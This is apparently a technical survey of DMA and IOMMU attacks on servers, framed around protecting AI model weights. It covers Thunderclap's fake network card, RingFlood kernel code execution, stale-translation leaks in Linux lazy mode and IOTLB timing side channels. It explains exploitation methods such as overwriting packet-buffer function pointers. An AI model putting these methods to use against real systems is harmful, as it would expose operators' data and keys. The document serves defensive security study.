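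VT-d also has protected memory regions, which are address ranges that no device may access by DMA. The firmware can define one region below 4 GiB and another above it. In Intel's design, early firmware places these regions on either side of a single area for DMA buffers. The regions need no translation tables, so protection can start soon after the firmware sets up DRAM. However, all devices share the buffer area, so one device can read or alter another's data there.

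The most precise method is for the firmware to use the IOMMU as an operating system would, mapping only the buffers its drivers are using. A later driver for EDK II, the open-source implementation of UEFI, extends this method to earlier stages of boot. According to Sheng's *Add IntelVTdDmarPei Driver*, the driver blocks all DMA before DRAM is ready, then opens only the buffers the firmware has allocated.

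This protection adds little time to boot. In tests on an Intel desktop-class platform, Yao and colleagues counted 895 changes to DMA permissions during a Windows boot. Each change took one to two microseconds on average, for a total of roughly two milliseconds.

Compatibility is a larger obstacle. A developer working on the open-source firmware coreboot blocked DMA to all usable memory and found that USB devices and disks stopped working, as recorded in *Configure early boot DMA protection with IOMMU* on GitHub. Drivers that need DMA have to request their buffers properly, and Intel's design allows a list of exceptions for older drivers that do not. Any device on the list can reach all of memory, and Yao and colleagues advise against using it on new machines. A server buyer should ask whether the firmware has such a list, since memory would be unprotected during boot from any network card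 or storage controller on it.

The protection also has to last until the kernel can take over. According to the white paper, EDK II by default turns the IOMMU off at ExitBootServices so that operating systems without IOMMU support can start. This again exposes the stage in which Morgan and colleagues altered the tables. Firmware can leave translation on instead, but the operating system must then be able to continue from the existing tables, or its devices will fail.

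Eclypsium dates the first boot-time DMA protection in the UEFI reference code to 2017 and the first products with it to 2019. Windows has been able to keep the protection on while it starts since version 1803, released in spring 2018. A server with an IOMMU may therefore still have firmware that never uses it, so an operator has to check both the firmware and how the kernel handles the hand-over.

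### Why a correct measurement is not enough

Many servers measure their boot code. Each component hashes the next one's code before running it and adds the hash to a register in the TPM, a security chip. A remote system can compare the register's value with the expected one and refuse to trust the machine if they differ.

The hash in the TPM describes a component's code at the moment of measurement. If a device later changes that code in DRAM, the hash still matches the original code while the CPU runs the altered code. *DEV and IOMMU*, from the firmware company 3mdeb, therefore gives a strict order for starting each component: protect its memory from DMA, measure it, then run it.

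Measured launch begins a new chain of measurements after the ordinary firmware has run, so the result depends less on that firmware. On AMD processors, the SKINIT instruction measures a small loader and starts it. The hardware also protects the 64 KB of memory around the loader from DMA. The loader must then turn on the IOMMU to protect the much larger kernel before measuring it.

3mdeb found that the two protections conflict. The IOMMU reads memory like any other device, so the 64 KB block is closed to it as well. If the loader puts the IOMMU's tables inside the block, the IOMMU cannot read them. If it puts the tables outside, or opens the block first, another device can alter them before the IOMMU starts.

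The company tried to avoid this by turning on the IOMMU while its tables were still unreadable. In four tests on a small AMD board, an old DMA controller tried to overwrite memory. In three of them, the IOMMU could not read its tables and blocked all DMA. In the fourth, the write succeeded because the IOMMU had loaded permissive tables earlier in the same boot and was still using cached permissions from them. It could not read the command to clear its cache.

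Software that ran before SKINIT could therefore weaken the protection of software that ran after it, although measured launch is meant to remove that dependence. AMD acknowledged the problem, and 3mdeb concluded that a complete solution would need new hardware or a firmware workaround. The result comes from an embedded board, and the test method does not work on AMD's later Family 17h processors, so the result does not show how AMD's newer servers behave.

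Intel's equivalent, Trusted Execution Technology (TXT), also needs protection from DMA. *Intel TXT DMA Protection Ranges* (Intel, 2020) describes a newer chipset mechanism that blocks device access to chosen areas of memory. Intel designed it mainly for TXT, but firmware can use it without TXT.

The order of these steps determines whether an operator who encrypts model weights can trust a measurement. A key server might release the decryption key only to machines whose TPM reports the expected boot code. If a network card changed the kernel after the measurement, the machine would still pass the check and receive the key. The altered kernel could then copy the weights after decrypting them.

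## A fake network card against an enabled IOMMU (Thunderclap)

When Linux runs in lazy or strict IOMMU mode, a plain PCILeech card can't read any memory because no driver has mapped any for it. A card that behaves like an ordinary product gets a driver, which maps memory for it. Markettos and colleagues built such a card for their 2019 study, Thunderclap, and used it to attack macOS, FreeBSD and Linux with the IOMMU enabled. They read the plaintext of a VPN connection running over a different network card, opened a root shell on a Mac and redirected the FreeBSD kernel to code of their choice.

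### A network card made of software

The hardware was an Intel Arria 10 FPGA with a built-in Arm processor. QEMU, an open-source emulator, includes a software model of the Intel 82574L gigabit network card for virtual machines. The researchers extracted this model and ran it on the FPGA's processor. The model responded when the target's driver accessed the card's registers, and the FPGA sent real PCIe requests when the model needed data from memory. The card also produced ordinary background traffic, such as requests for a network address.

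Every system in the study already had a driver for the 82574L. After accepting the fake card, the driver set up ring buffers and opened memory to the card as it would for a real one. A second program on the FPGA tracked the model's state so that it could find the packet buffers and send its own requests to the memory around them. The team could also run the FPGA without the model, as a plain card, and compare the results.

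The nine target machines were mostly laptops and desktops. One had a Xeon E5-2670 on an Intel server board and ran FreeBSD and Ubuntu. Only macOS used the IOMMU by default, so the researchers had to turn it on in the other systems where they could. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.1 left it off even though it had passed a Common Criteria EAL4+ security evaluation. Apple had acted early because the first FireWire and Thunderbolt attacks focused on Macs. Markettos and colleagues suggest that Linux and FreeBSD left the IOMMU off because of its effect on performance.

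| System | IOMMU by default | Translation tables | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 7, 8.1, 10 Home and Pro | Not used | None | A plain card could read and write all of memory |
| Windows 10 Enterprise with virtualization-based security | Off, because the feature is optional | One for all devices | A plain card could reach almost all of memory, except a protected container and the hypervisor |
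| macOS 10.10 to 10.13 | On | One for all devices | VPN plaintext from another card; a root shell, until Apple's fix in 10.12.4 |
| FreeBSD 11 and TrueOS 10.3 | Off | One per device | Control over which kernel code ran next |
| Ubuntu 16.04, Fedora 25, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.1 | Off | One per device | Kernel stacks, traffic between local programs and VPN plaintext |

On Windows, the attacking card did not need to imitate a network card, because Windows did not restrict its memory access. Microsoft responded in 2018 with Kernel DMA Protection, a feature of Windows 10 version 1803 that lets a device access only the memory allocated to it. The first version covered only Thunderbolt devices, so it did not protect against a card in an internal slot. Older machines also needed a firmware update from their manufacturer.

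### One table for all devices, or one for each

On macOS, all devices shared one IOMMU page table, and the network stack kept its packet buffers mapped from early in boot until shutdown. Any device could therefore read the machine's network traffic continuously.

To demonstrate this, the researchers set up a VPN connection through a Mac's built-in network controller and then plugged in the fake card over Thunderbolt. macOS attached drivers only to approved Thunderbolt devices, so the card reported the ID of an approved one. The card then read plaintext from the VPN connection in the pages that macOS had opened to it, because the VPN software had processed the data in place, in memory that every device could read. On a GPU server where all devices share one IOMMU table, a compromised drive could read model weights as they arrived through the network card.

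The shared table also meant that the attacker didn't need to imitate a network card. The team repeated its root shell attack on macOS with the plain FPGA, which had no driver, and it succeeded again. This version was less precisely timed and filled the system log with IOMMU faults, which macOS ignored.

FreeBSD gave each device its own table, which stopped the plain card completely. A card that reported a network card's ID but did not behave like one got no further, because the driver failed to attach. With one table per device, an attacker must either imitate a working device or compromise one. An attacker who has compromised the firmware of an installed network card has already done the latter.

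### What else lies on the page

FreeBSD's IOMMU tables did not stop the fully functional fake card, because FreeBSD, like macOS, kept control data on the same pages as packets. Both systems store packets in structures called mbufs. On macOS, an mbuf is 256 bytes long and starts with management data, which can include a pointer to a function that the kernel calls when it frees the buffer. The card needs access only to the packet, but it can also change this pointer. It also controls when the kernel frees the buffer, because the kernel waits for the card to report that it has finished with the packet.

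An attacker who can change the pointer still needs a useful address to put there. macOS loads its kernel at a random offset at each boot to make such addresses hard to guess. But its storage and USB drivers had left a kernel address in pages open to all devices, and the researchers could calculate the offset from it. They then made the kernel start a terminal with administrator rights on macOS 10.11.5. On TrueOS 10.3, a desktop version of FreeBSD, they did not need to calculate an offset because FreeBSD did not randomize its kernel's location.

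In macOS 10.12.4, Apple introduced a fix that combines the pointer with a secret value that devices cannot read, a technique called pointer blinding. It also moved the flags that the attack had to modify out of the card's reach. The original attack no longer worked, but the researchers could still crash the kernel.

*Characterizing, Exploiting, and Detecting DMA Code Injection Vulnerabilities* (Markuze, Vargaftik and colleagues, 2021) identified a weakness in the blinding. The pointer has only two legitimate values, so an attacker who has worked out the kernel's random offset can also recover the secret. The paper did not demonstrate this on a Mac. FreeBSD's developers told the Thunderclap team that malicious peripherals were outside their threat model for security fixes. As far as Markuze and colleagues knew, the FreeBSD flaw was still there in October 2020.

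Linux had a better layout because it kept the main structure describing each packet, including its function pointers, on a different page from the packet data. But it allocated the data buffers from the same general pool as other kernel memory, so a 2 KiB packet buffer could share its page with 2 KiB of unrelated data. On a Fedora 25 desktop, Markettos and colleagues examined the pages that a genuine Intel network card could access. One held a table of functions that the kernel uses to rewrite network addresses. The card had write access to this page, so malicious firmware could have changed the table and diverted outgoing packets. The researchers inferred this from the page's contents and did not carry out the attack.

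### A mapping the card never gives back

A driver leaves a packet's mapping in place until the card reports that it has sent the packet. The researchers changed their card to stop reporting this. Linux treated the card as still busy and left the mappings open, while other parts of the kernel kept using the rest of each mapped page.

The card could then read the data as it changed. It had read-only access to the kernel stacks of system calls, which revealed where the kernel's code and data were in memory. It could also read VPN plaintext and traffic on local sockets, which programs such as SSH agents use for authentication.

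Strict mode does not prevent this, because it acts only when the driver removes a mapping. (The next section covers a separate weakness in lazy mode.) But Linux limits how long a card can hold a buffer for an outgoing packet. According to Markuze and colleagues, if the card doesn't report that it has sent the packet, a timeout occurs, usually after a few seconds, and the driver then resets the card and releases all its buffers. Repeated unexplained resets of a network card are therefore worth investigating.

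These leaks are unlikely to expose much of a model directly. Linux's page cache uses whole pages, and the kernel cannot allocate a page to the cache while a packet buffer still occupies part of it. The leaked data is mostly small kernel data, but it may include a credential for the storage server. By changing a function pointer, the attacker can also take control of the kernel and thus access all the weights in host memory.

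The Thunderclap card also bypassed the IOMMU on Linux completely by using ATS, which has its own section below.

### How often buffers share their pages

Thunderclap found individual flaws in four operating systems. Markuze and colleagues searched the Linux kernel systematically and identified four types of vulnerability in which a mapped page exposes more than its buffer.

| What shares the page with the buffer | Cause | Found in Linux 5.0 |
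|---|---|---|
| The rest of the driver's own data structure | The driver maps a buffer embedded in a larger structure | 156 mapping calls that expose function pointers |
| Metadata that the operating system stores with the buffer | The kernel's design | 464 mapping calls that expose packet metadata |
| Another buffer with its own mapping | An allocator places several buffers on one page | 344 mapping calls |
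| Unrelated kernel data | Chance, because buffers come from the general pool | Visible only while the kernel runs |

A driver developer can usually fix the first type with a local change. The others come from shared parts of the kernel, so even a carefully written driver can have them.

The counts come from SPADE, a tool that Markuze and colleagues wrote to trace mapped buffers through the kernel's source code. It examined 1,019 mapping calls, and they report a potential vulnerability in 742, or 72.8%. Their abstract gives this as 72% of device drivers, but the figure counts calls. It also seems slightly too high, because the 742 is the sum of six categories, and one of them, with 54 calls, is described as part of another. Without that overlap, the share would be at most 67.5%.

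For the fourth type, the team built a second tool, D-KASAN, which monitors a running kernel. While a test machine with light network traffic downloaded and compiled a large software project, D-KASAN found many cases of file system and network data on memory pages that devices could access.

Measurements of buffer sizes help explain why sharing is so common. In *DMAAUTH*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) logged 5.2 million mappings in Linux 6.1 during network and storage benchmarks. The buffers ranged from one byte to 512 KiB, and only 30.2% were a multiple of the page size, so the rest could not fill their pages exactly. The devices were emulated and included a gigabit network card, an NVMe drive and USB equipment but no GPU, so the percentage may differ on a GPU server.

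### An attack on a Linux server in spite of strict mode

Markettos and colleagues had credited Linux with keeping function pointers away from packet data, but Markuze and colleagues showed that this was only partly true. Linux stores a second structure at the end of every packet buffer, where the card can reach it. One field in that structure can lead the kernel to a function that the kernel calls when it releases the packet.

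To run code this way, a card needs write access to the field and the kernel address of a buffer that it has filled. It must also change the field when the kernel will not overwrite the change. Strict mode should prevent a change at that time, because the driver can remove the mapping before the kernel fills in the structure. However, network drivers often place two receive buffers on one page. After the kernel removes the first buffer's mapping, the card can still reach the whole page through the second buffer's mapping.

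The kernel address was predictable because Linux starts the same drivers in the same order at every boot, so they tend to receive the same memory. When the team restarted a test machine 256 times, many of the network driver's pages recurred in more than half of the boots with kernel 5.0 and in more than 95% with kernel 4.15. An attacker with an identical machine could learn the likely addresses in advance.

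The researchers used their attack, RingFlood, to run their own code in the kernel of a 28-core Dell PowerEdge R730 server with its Intel IOMMU enabled. A FireWire device replaced the malicious network card, and the researchers gave it the card's translation table so that it had the same access. The experiment therefore tested what a compromised card could do with its mappings, but not whether anyone could compromise the card's firmware.

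Large servers may be easier targets because a driver usually sets up receive buffers for each CPU core, and an attacker is more likely to guess an address within the buffers when they take up more memory. On a 32-core machine, the Mellanox driver allocated 2 GB for each network port in kernel 4.15 and 64 MB in kernel 5.0.

Markuze and colleagues also describe a variant for hosts that forward packets between networks. A malicious card could alter a forwarded packet's metadata so that the driver maps other pages, from anywhere in memory, for the card to read. The card could then read weights directly from the page cache without running any code on the host. Linux servers usually have forwarding off by default, but container software often turns it on. Markuze and colleagues do not report testing this variant.

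### Copying the data instead of sharing the page

*True IOMMU Protection from DMA Attacks* (Markuze, Morrison and Tsafrir, 2016) proposed shadow buffers, which are bounce buffers permanently mapped for one device.

When a driver maps an outgoing packet, the kernel copies the packet into a shadow buffer and gives the card the shadow buffer's address. An incoming packet arrives in a shadow buffer, and the kernel copies it out when the driver ends the mapping. The card can still change the shadow buffer after that, but the changes don't affect the kernel's copy. A card that keeps a buffer mapped can't read unrelated kernel data, because that data never enters the shadow area.

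Copying a 1,500-byte packet took less time than removing a translation from the IOTLB, which took about 2,000 CPU cycles on the Intel processors of the time and required cores to wait for each other. In tests with a 40 Gb/s network card, shadow buffers reduced throughput by 0% to 25% compared with no IOMMU and increased CPU use by less than 20%. They achieved up to five times the throughput of strict mode.

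The saving shrinks as buffers grow. For very large buffers, Markuze, Morrison and Tsafrir copy only the partly filled pages at the beginning and end, and map the full pages between them as usual. They mention GPUs as a typical case. Most of a large pinned buffer of weights would therefore stay directly accessible to the GPU, while copying the edges would protect unrelated data on those pages. Their tests ran at 40 Gb/s, a tenth of the speed of the 400 Gb/s cards in current clusters.

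Markettos and colleagues were less optimistic about using this method for every device. They placed an analyser between several PCIe cards and a motherboard and recorded which addresses the cards used. A network card kept reusing a small part of memory, which suits permanent buffers. Storage transfers used much larger blocks, and a GPU running games and graphics benchmarks accessed small blocks across a much wider area. They did not test AI workloads, but the GPU's accesses spread further when its data no longer fit in GPU memory, as also happens when a model is too large for a GPU.

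Wang and colleagues propose DMAAUTH, a design that avoids copying. The kernel adds a cryptographic signature to each address it gives a device, and a new hardware unit on the bus checks every request against the signature and the buffer's exact limits. On an FPGA prototype, this reduced throughput by 1.0% and added 1.8% to CPU use. DMAAUTH would require changes to server hardware. Wang and colleagues assume that GPUs and their firmware are trustworthy, so the design does not address a compromised GPU.

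### Internal slots in current Linux

Linux adopted bounce buffers after Thunderclap, but only for devices it classes as untrusted. Intel's changes for kernel 4.21, released as 5.0, cited the study. The changes turned on the IOMMU for Thunderbolt ports and disabled ATS there.

Wang and colleagues confirmed in 2024 that cards in internal slots are still not treated as untrusted. The host therefore doesn't use bounce buffers for a network card, GPU or drive inside a server, and any other protection against these devices depends on the host's general IOMMU mode. An administrator can choose strict mode for the whole host, but the pages that drivers map can still contain other data.

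The kernel's developers have known about the problem for years, and told the Thunderclap team that such attacks were within their threat model but hard to solve for all of Linux's uses. In 2025 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, answered a newer report of driver flaws with "We trust the hardware pretty implicitly", adding that some parts of the kernel were beginning to question that trust. But Li's March 2026 proposal for AMD machines would have left the host's own devices unconfined by default. Kroah-Hartman's reply and Li's proposal are consistent with internal cards still being trusted, though neither is a test of a 2026 kernel.

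### Memory that the driver and device have to share

Kroah-Hartman was replying to Johannesmeyer, Isemann and colleagues, whose paper *Dynamic Detection of Vulnerable DMA Race Conditions* (2025) examines attacks that would remain even if an IOMMU could protect each byte separately. Drivers and devices need some memory that both can use at any time, such as for ring buffers and commands. A malicious device can change this memory while the driver is relying on it.

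In one kind of error, the driver checks a value and then reads it again before using it, which gives the device time to change it. In the other, the driver writes a value into shared memory and later reads it back without checking it, assuming it is unchanged. The second error is easier to exploit because the value may stay in shared memory for a long time, often from boot. It accounted for 99% of the vulnerabilities that the researchers traced to shared memory.

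The DMA pool, a widely used kernel component for small DMA buffers, has this flaw. It divides a large shared buffer into blocks, and each free block holds a pointer to the next. If a device changes a pointer, the kernel may later give a driver an address elsewhere in kernel memory as if it were a free block. The driver then overwrites whatever is there. Bounce buffers do not prevent this, because the device writes only to memory it is supposed to use.

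The team's tool, DMARacer, tracks the kernel's accesses to DMA memory and follows any data that a device could have altered. In Linux 6.5.8 it found 817 improper accesses and 344 operations that such data could make dangerous. The figure of 817 overstates the security problem because it includes 576 cases in which the kernel used a buffer while it belonged to the device. Johannesmeyer and colleagues regard these mainly as a reliability fault, and 455 of them were in a single driver for VMware's virtual network card.

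The 344 dangerous operations matter more, since 312 of them are memory writes whose address a device could at least partly control. All 344 are potential vulnerabilities rather than working attacks. The researchers could check 56 of the 344 by hand and judged 9% of those to be false alarms.

Most of the kernel's DMA code remains untested, because DMARacer can analyse a driver only while it runs, and the team used 147 devices that QEMU can emulate. These covered 68 of the 1,631 places where Linux maps or allocates DMA memory, and 37 of the 68 had at least one error. The affected network drivers were mainly for older cards from Intel, AMD, DEC and Realtek. To test a GPU server's drivers in the same way, its operator would need to run them on an instrumented kernel with the real cards installed. DMARacer makes basic kernel operations about five times slower, so the operator would have to do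 this on a test machine before the server goes into service.

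## Stale translations and the 2024 deferred-invalidation exploit

The attacks in the previous section use pages that a driver has mapped for the card. In lazy mode, a card can also reach pages after the driver has unmapped them, because the IOTLB still holds the old translations. By then the kernel may have given those pages to another device. In 2024, researchers at Boston University used stale translations to make a malicious network card read data that a disk was writing to memory, though only on an emulated machine.

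### One mapping from start to finish

Suppose a driver maps a packet's buffer so that a network card can read it, and the card's read leaves a translation in the IOTLB. When the card reports that it has sent the packet, the driver removes the mapping and frees the buffer.

In both modes, the kernel removes the page table entry at this point. In strict mode, it also tells the IOMMU to clear the cached translation and waits for it to finish before the driver can free the buffer. In lazy mode, the kernel adds the translation to a list to clear later, so the driver can free the buffer while the card can still reach it.

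The timeline below follows one memory page that first holds a packet and then part of a model file read from a drive. The times are illustrative, except for the 10 ms limit, which comes from Linux.

| Time | Event | What the page holds | Card's access in strict mode | Card's access in lazy mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver maps the buffer | Packet | Yes | Yes |
| 20 µs | The card reads the packet | Packet | Yes | Yes |
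| 50 µs | The driver withdraws the mapping and frees the page | Old packet | No | **Yes** |
| 100 µs | The kernel gives the page to the drive's driver | Old packet | No | **Yes** |
| 200 µs | The drive writes to the page | Part of a model file | No | **Yes** |
| 10 ms at the latest | The kernel clears the IOTLB | Part of a model file | No | No |

A stale translation works only while it stays in the IOTLB. If newer translations replace it, the IOMMU checks the page table, finds no entry and blocks the card's access. A stale translation also keeps its original permission, so the card can read the page's new contents through an old mapping for an outgoing packet, or overwrite them through one for an incoming packet.

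### Why Linux waits, and for how long

Clearing a single translation is slow. In *IOMMU Deferred Invalidation Vulnerability* (2024), Rajapaksha, Delshadtehrani and colleagues measured an average of 2,548 CPU cycles for each one on an Intel Xeon Silver 4314 and 6,968 on an AMD EPYC 7402P. At those processors' clock speeds, that is about 1.1 and 2.5 microseconds. The slowest cases took more than 10 microseconds on both.

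Invalidation is slow partly because the kernel writes the command to a queue in DRAM, and the IOMMU has to fetch it from there. The IOMMU may also have cached intermediate levels of the page table, up to three for a four-level table, and it must search and clear those caches too. A fast network card can require millions of mappings per second, so these delays reduce its throughput. The next section gives the measurements.

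Lazy mode avoids most of this work by clearing many translations at once. In the Linux kernel's source code, each CPU core has a queue with 256 places for withdrawn mappings. The kernel clears all of a device's cached translations when a queue fills or a 10 ms timer runs out. If it cannot set up the queues, it uses strict mode instead.

The window is therefore often shorter than 10 ms on a busy server. A core that removes 100,000 mappings a second fills its queue in about 2.6 ms. On a quiet machine, the timer usually expires before the queue fills.

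Linux does not assign an IOVA to a new buffer until it has cleared the old translation, because the device would otherwise reach the wrong page by accident. However, the driver can free the physical page without waiting for this. That does not affect a well-behaved device, which has no reason to use an old address.

The source code also contains a 32,768-entry queue and a one-second timer, which Schnelle (2023) added for virtual machines on IBM's s390 mainframes. They do not apply to ordinary x86 or Arm servers.

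### Which machines use lazy mode

The kernel defaults to lazy mode on Intel and AMD machines and strict mode on Arm, partly for historical reasons. When Zhen Lei and Murphy added a general setting for lazy mode, it at first covered only Arm, and they made strict the default, the opposite of Intel's existing default.

Some distributors have since changed the Arm default. Righi's 2020 patch made lazy mode the default in Ubuntu's kernel for Amazon's cloud. Xia and Xie did the same for Arm machines in the 6.6 kernel of openEuler, a Linux distribution that began at Huawei. They reported that a 25 Gb/s network card reached 23.5 Gb/s in lazy mode and 18 to 20 Gb/s in strict mode.

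An administrator can choose either mode at boot. On x86, an older Intel- or AMD-specific option that selects strict mode overrides the general setting, so checking the boot log is more reliable than checking the general setting alone.

### A network card that read a disk's data

Rajapaksha and colleagues considered two attacks that use a stale translation. A card could change an incoming packet after the firewall has inspected it, or it could read a page that the kernel has given to another device. They built the second attack, which they believed to be the first published exploit of lazy mode.

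The 2024 exploit targeted a virtual PC running in QEMU, the emulator that also supplied Thunderclap's fake network card. The PC had two CPU cores, 1 GB of memory and an Intel IOMMU, and ran Linux 6.4 in lazy mode. The malicious device was an emulated Intel 82574L network card, and the victim was a SATA disk. Each device had its own IOMMU page table, so the card had no permission to read the disk's buffers.

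The researchers changed the emulated card to remember the addresses of packets it had sent. After a legitimate read, it also tried one of the old addresses. They filled the disk with a single repeated value to make its data recognizable, then ran ordinary network and disk benchmarks to keep both devices busy.

QEMU's records showed that the kernel often reassigned pages from the network card to the disk before it cleared the old translations. During the attack, the card consistently obtained the disk's repeated value. Some of these leaks came instead from the page sharing described in the previous section, in which buffers for both devices lie on one page. Rajapaksha and colleagues do not report how much data leaked or how much came from each cause.

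Murphy defends lazy mode on the grounds that the kernel seldom reuses a page that a device could recently access. The experiment shows that such reuse can be routine when a network card and a disk are both busy, as is normal when a server is loading a model.

### What the emulator leaves open

The experiment ran a real Linux kernel on hardware emulated by QEMU. It is good evidence about Linux, which freed and reused the pages before invalidating their translations, just as it would on a physical machine. It is weaker evidence about the IOMMU, because the attack also needs the hardware to keep a translation until another device's data arrives.

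QEMU's IOTLB holds 1,024 translations, while Rajapaksha and colleagues cite 32 for real hardware. They suggest that a malicious card could keep a translation in the cache by using it repeatedly. In *DEVIOUS* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues found that the IOTLB of an Intel Xeon Silver 4316 holds 256 translations of 4 KiB pages, in 32 sets of eight. When a set is full, the IOMMU discards the least recently used translation. Regular use should therefore keep a stale translation in the cache on that processor, although Kim and colleagues did not test this attack.

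The small virtual machine may also have made the attack easier. Linux tends to reuse a freed page on the CPU core that freed it. With only two cores, the network card's driver and the disk's driver will often share one. On a server with a hundred cores, they may run on different cores, and fewer pages would pass directly from one device to the other. A test with an FPGA card in a physical server would settle both questions, but Rajapaksha and colleagues left it for future work.

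### Marking a translation as unusable

Rajapaksha and colleagues propose a change to the IOMMU that would close the window without the full overhead of strict mode. Each IOTLB entry gets one extra bit, which shows whether the translation is still valid. When a driver removes a mapping, the kernel writes the IOVA and the device's requester ID to a new register in the IOMMU. The IOMMU finds the matching entry and clears its bit. If the device tries to use that entry again, the IOMMU returns an error.

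The kernel still clears the IOTLB in batches, as in lazy mode. The saving comes from the IOMMU no longer having to fetch a command from DRAM or clear its caches that hold intermediate page table levels each time the kernel withdraws a mapping.

The team added this design to QEMU and the Linux kernel and measured network throughput on a virtual machine with eight cores.

| Configuration | Throughput |
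|---|---|
| No IOMMU | 5.52 Gb/s |
| Lazy mode | 4.73 Gb/s |
| Proposed design | 3.95 Gb/s |
| Proposed design with bounce buffers | 3.82 Gb/s |
| Strict mode | 3.51 Gb/s |
| Strict mode with bounce buffers | 3.47 Gb/s |

The proposed design was 12.7% faster than strict mode but 16% slower than lazy mode, so it recovered a little over a third of the throughput that strict mode loses.

In five repetitions of the attack, the design blocked every leak through a stale translation. A small amount of disk data still leaked through shared pages, as it did in strict mode. Adding bounce buffers stopped those leaks.

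The 12.7% figure is a weak prediction for real hardware. To justify using an emulator, the team compared it with a physical server that had a 200 Gb/s network card. Strict mode reached 71% of lazy mode's throughput on the server and 77% in QEMU, which is reasonably close. But the emulated machine was 19% faster with the IOMMU off than in lazy mode, while the server's speed barely changed. The comparison also could not include the new register, since no physical IOMMU has one. All cores write to that register, one at a time, and the delays could grow on a server with many more cores than the eight in the test.

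The design needs new processors, so operators of existing servers must choose between strict mode and software methods. The shadow buffers described in the previous section avoid the problem because they are permanently mapped. Rajapaksha and colleagues also discuss DAMN, an earlier system by Markuze and others that copies only the parts of a packet the kernel processes. It comes close to lazy mode's throughput but works only for network traffic.

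### How much this exposes model weights

The choice between lazy and strict mode matters only in the moments after a driver unmaps memory. Pinned buffers, which hold weights on their way to the GPU, generally stay mapped until the program releases them. Memory registered for RDMA, in which a network card reads and writes application memory directly for a remote machine, also stays mapped while in use. The GPU or network card can therefore reach these buffers for the whole job in either mode.

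The Boston attack could apply to network packets and disk reads, because their buffers are constantly replaced. When a server loads a model from a local drive, the drive writes the file into newly allocated pages of the page cache. Some of those pages may have held outgoing packets a moment earlier. A network card with malicious firmware could then read pieces of the model without permission. Each piece stays exposed for 10 ms at most, even if the page remains in the cache for days.

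The IOTLB's size also limits the theft. On the Xeon that Kim and colleagues measured, it holds 256 translations of 4 KiB pages, which cover 1 MiB, and other devices share that space. A separate part of the cache holds 128 translations of 2 MiB pages, but packet buffers rarely need pages that large. A terabyte of weights fills about 244 million small pages, and the card cannot choose which of them the kernel places in the card's old buffers. An attacker would collect scattered fragments and have to wait through many loads to assemble a complete model.

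A credential or disk key fits on one page, so a read that happens to hit that page could expose it. Stale write access is also dangerous, because the kernel may reuse the page for its own data. The Boston team did not test either case.

Strict mode therefore removes a real but narrow exposure for an operator worried about compromised network cards. It is more useful with bounce buffers, because a card without stale translations may still be able to read other data on the pages it is allowed to use.

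### Kernel addresses in shared page tables

Old translations can also persist without lazy mode. With shared virtual addressing, some accelerators can use a program's own page tables instead of separate device tables, so the program and the device can use the same addresses. On x86 processors, a program's page tables also contain the kernel's addresses, which are marked as off limits to ordinary programs.

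The IOMMU may cache parts of those kernel entries while it searches the tables. When the kernel frees a page that held part of its own page table, it has to clear both the CPU's and the IOMMU's cached copies. If it clears only the CPU's, the IOMMU may treat whatever the page holds next as a page table. Linux developers took up this problem in 2025. Strict mode covers only the mappings that drivers create and remove for DMA, so it does not solve the problem. An operator whose accelerators use shared virtual addressing should check that the installed kernel has a fix, or turn the feature off.

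### Timing leaks through a shared IOTLB

A cached translation can reveal information even when it is up to date. Devices under the same root port usually share an IOTLB, even if they belong to different virtual machines. When one device's requests push out another device's translations, the second device's next requests take longer. A tenant can learn when a neighbour's device is active by measuring how long its own requests take. The IOMMU raises no fault, since every request goes to memory that the tenant is allowed to use.

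In *IOTLB-SC*, Tiemann, Eisenbarth and Weissman (2023) placed an FPGA card on the same IOMMU as an NVIDIA Tesla T4 in a Dell PowerEdge R740 server. A missing translation delayed the FPGA's requests by 65 to 85 of its clock cycles, or roughly 325 to 425 nanoseconds. The T4 ran a database, and each query left a clear trace in the IOTLB. Queries that returned no rows, one row and 409,600 rows left the same trace, so the FPGA could tell little beyond whether the GPU was in use.

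Tiemann and colleagues give two reasons. GPUs usually fetch data in large blocks, so the pattern of requests does not depend on the data's contents. The CPU also read the query results directly from the GPU, and the IOMMU does not translate such transfers.

Kim and colleagues obtained more detail with ordinary data centre devices. They used an NVIDIA A100 GPU and Mellanox BlueField-2 network cards with a Xeon Silver 4316 server. Because they had worked out how the IOTLB assigns addresses to its 32 sets, they could watch a single set instead of the whole cache.

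| Observing device | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FPGA card (Tiemann and colleagues) | T4 GPU running a database | Whether the GPU is in use |
| GPU in one virtual machine (Kim and colleagues) | Cooperating GPU in another virtual machine | Secret messages at 2.54 kb/s, with 2.18% of bits wrong |
| A100 GPU in one virtual machine (Kim and colleagues) | Network card in another virtual machine | Arrival times of SSH keystrokes, within 0.81 ms of a packet capture on average |
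| Remote RDMA card (Kim and colleagues) | Key-value store | Whether another client requested a given item, with accuracy rising from 89% to 99% over 20 observations |
| Remote RDMA card (Kim and colleagues) | GPU drawing web pages | Which of 100 websites the user opened, with 98.9% accuracy |

The keystroke attack worked because a network card's ring buffer stays at one address and the card reads it for every incoming packet. The observing GPU therefore measured a delay in the same IOTLB set each time someone typed a character. The intervals between keystrokes can help an attacker guess the text, but Kim and colleagues recorded only the timing and did not recover any words.

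In the remote attacks, a single missing translation added 1,145 CPU cycles to a measurement, which was hard to distinguish from network noise. The attacker could order its requests so that one missing translation became eight, which raised the difference to 6,323 cycles. Distance therefore does little to protect a machine that accepts RDMA requests from untrusted clients.

In the website test, the user could visit only sites on a known list. Accuracy fell to 86.8% with 300 sites, and to 79% with 100 sites when another device kept three-quarters of the IOTLB busy. An attacker would have to retrain the classifier for a different GPU or browser version.

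None of these attacks reads the contents of memory, so they cannot copy weights directly. A program that already has access to secrets could use the IOTLB to send them out of a virtual machine with no network connection. At 2.54 kb/s, sending a 32-byte disk key would take a tenth of a second. Kim and colleagues give a rate of 40.64 kb/s when the two GPUs use 16 sets, which is 16 times the rate for one set. Even at that speed, sending the 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 319 days. Neither study tested an AI workload, so it is unclear how much a neighbour could learn about a model from how its GPUs fetch data.

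A provider can prevent these leaks by never placing two customers' devices on the same IOMMU, but this limits how many customers a server can host. Tiemann and colleagues give the example of a motherboard with eight slots and four IOMMUs, which could host only four isolated customers with one GPU each. In GPU servers, the network cards and GPUs under a common switch also share a root port, so renting them out separately creates the arrangement these attacks need. An operator that runs only its own software on the whole server faces much less risk from them.

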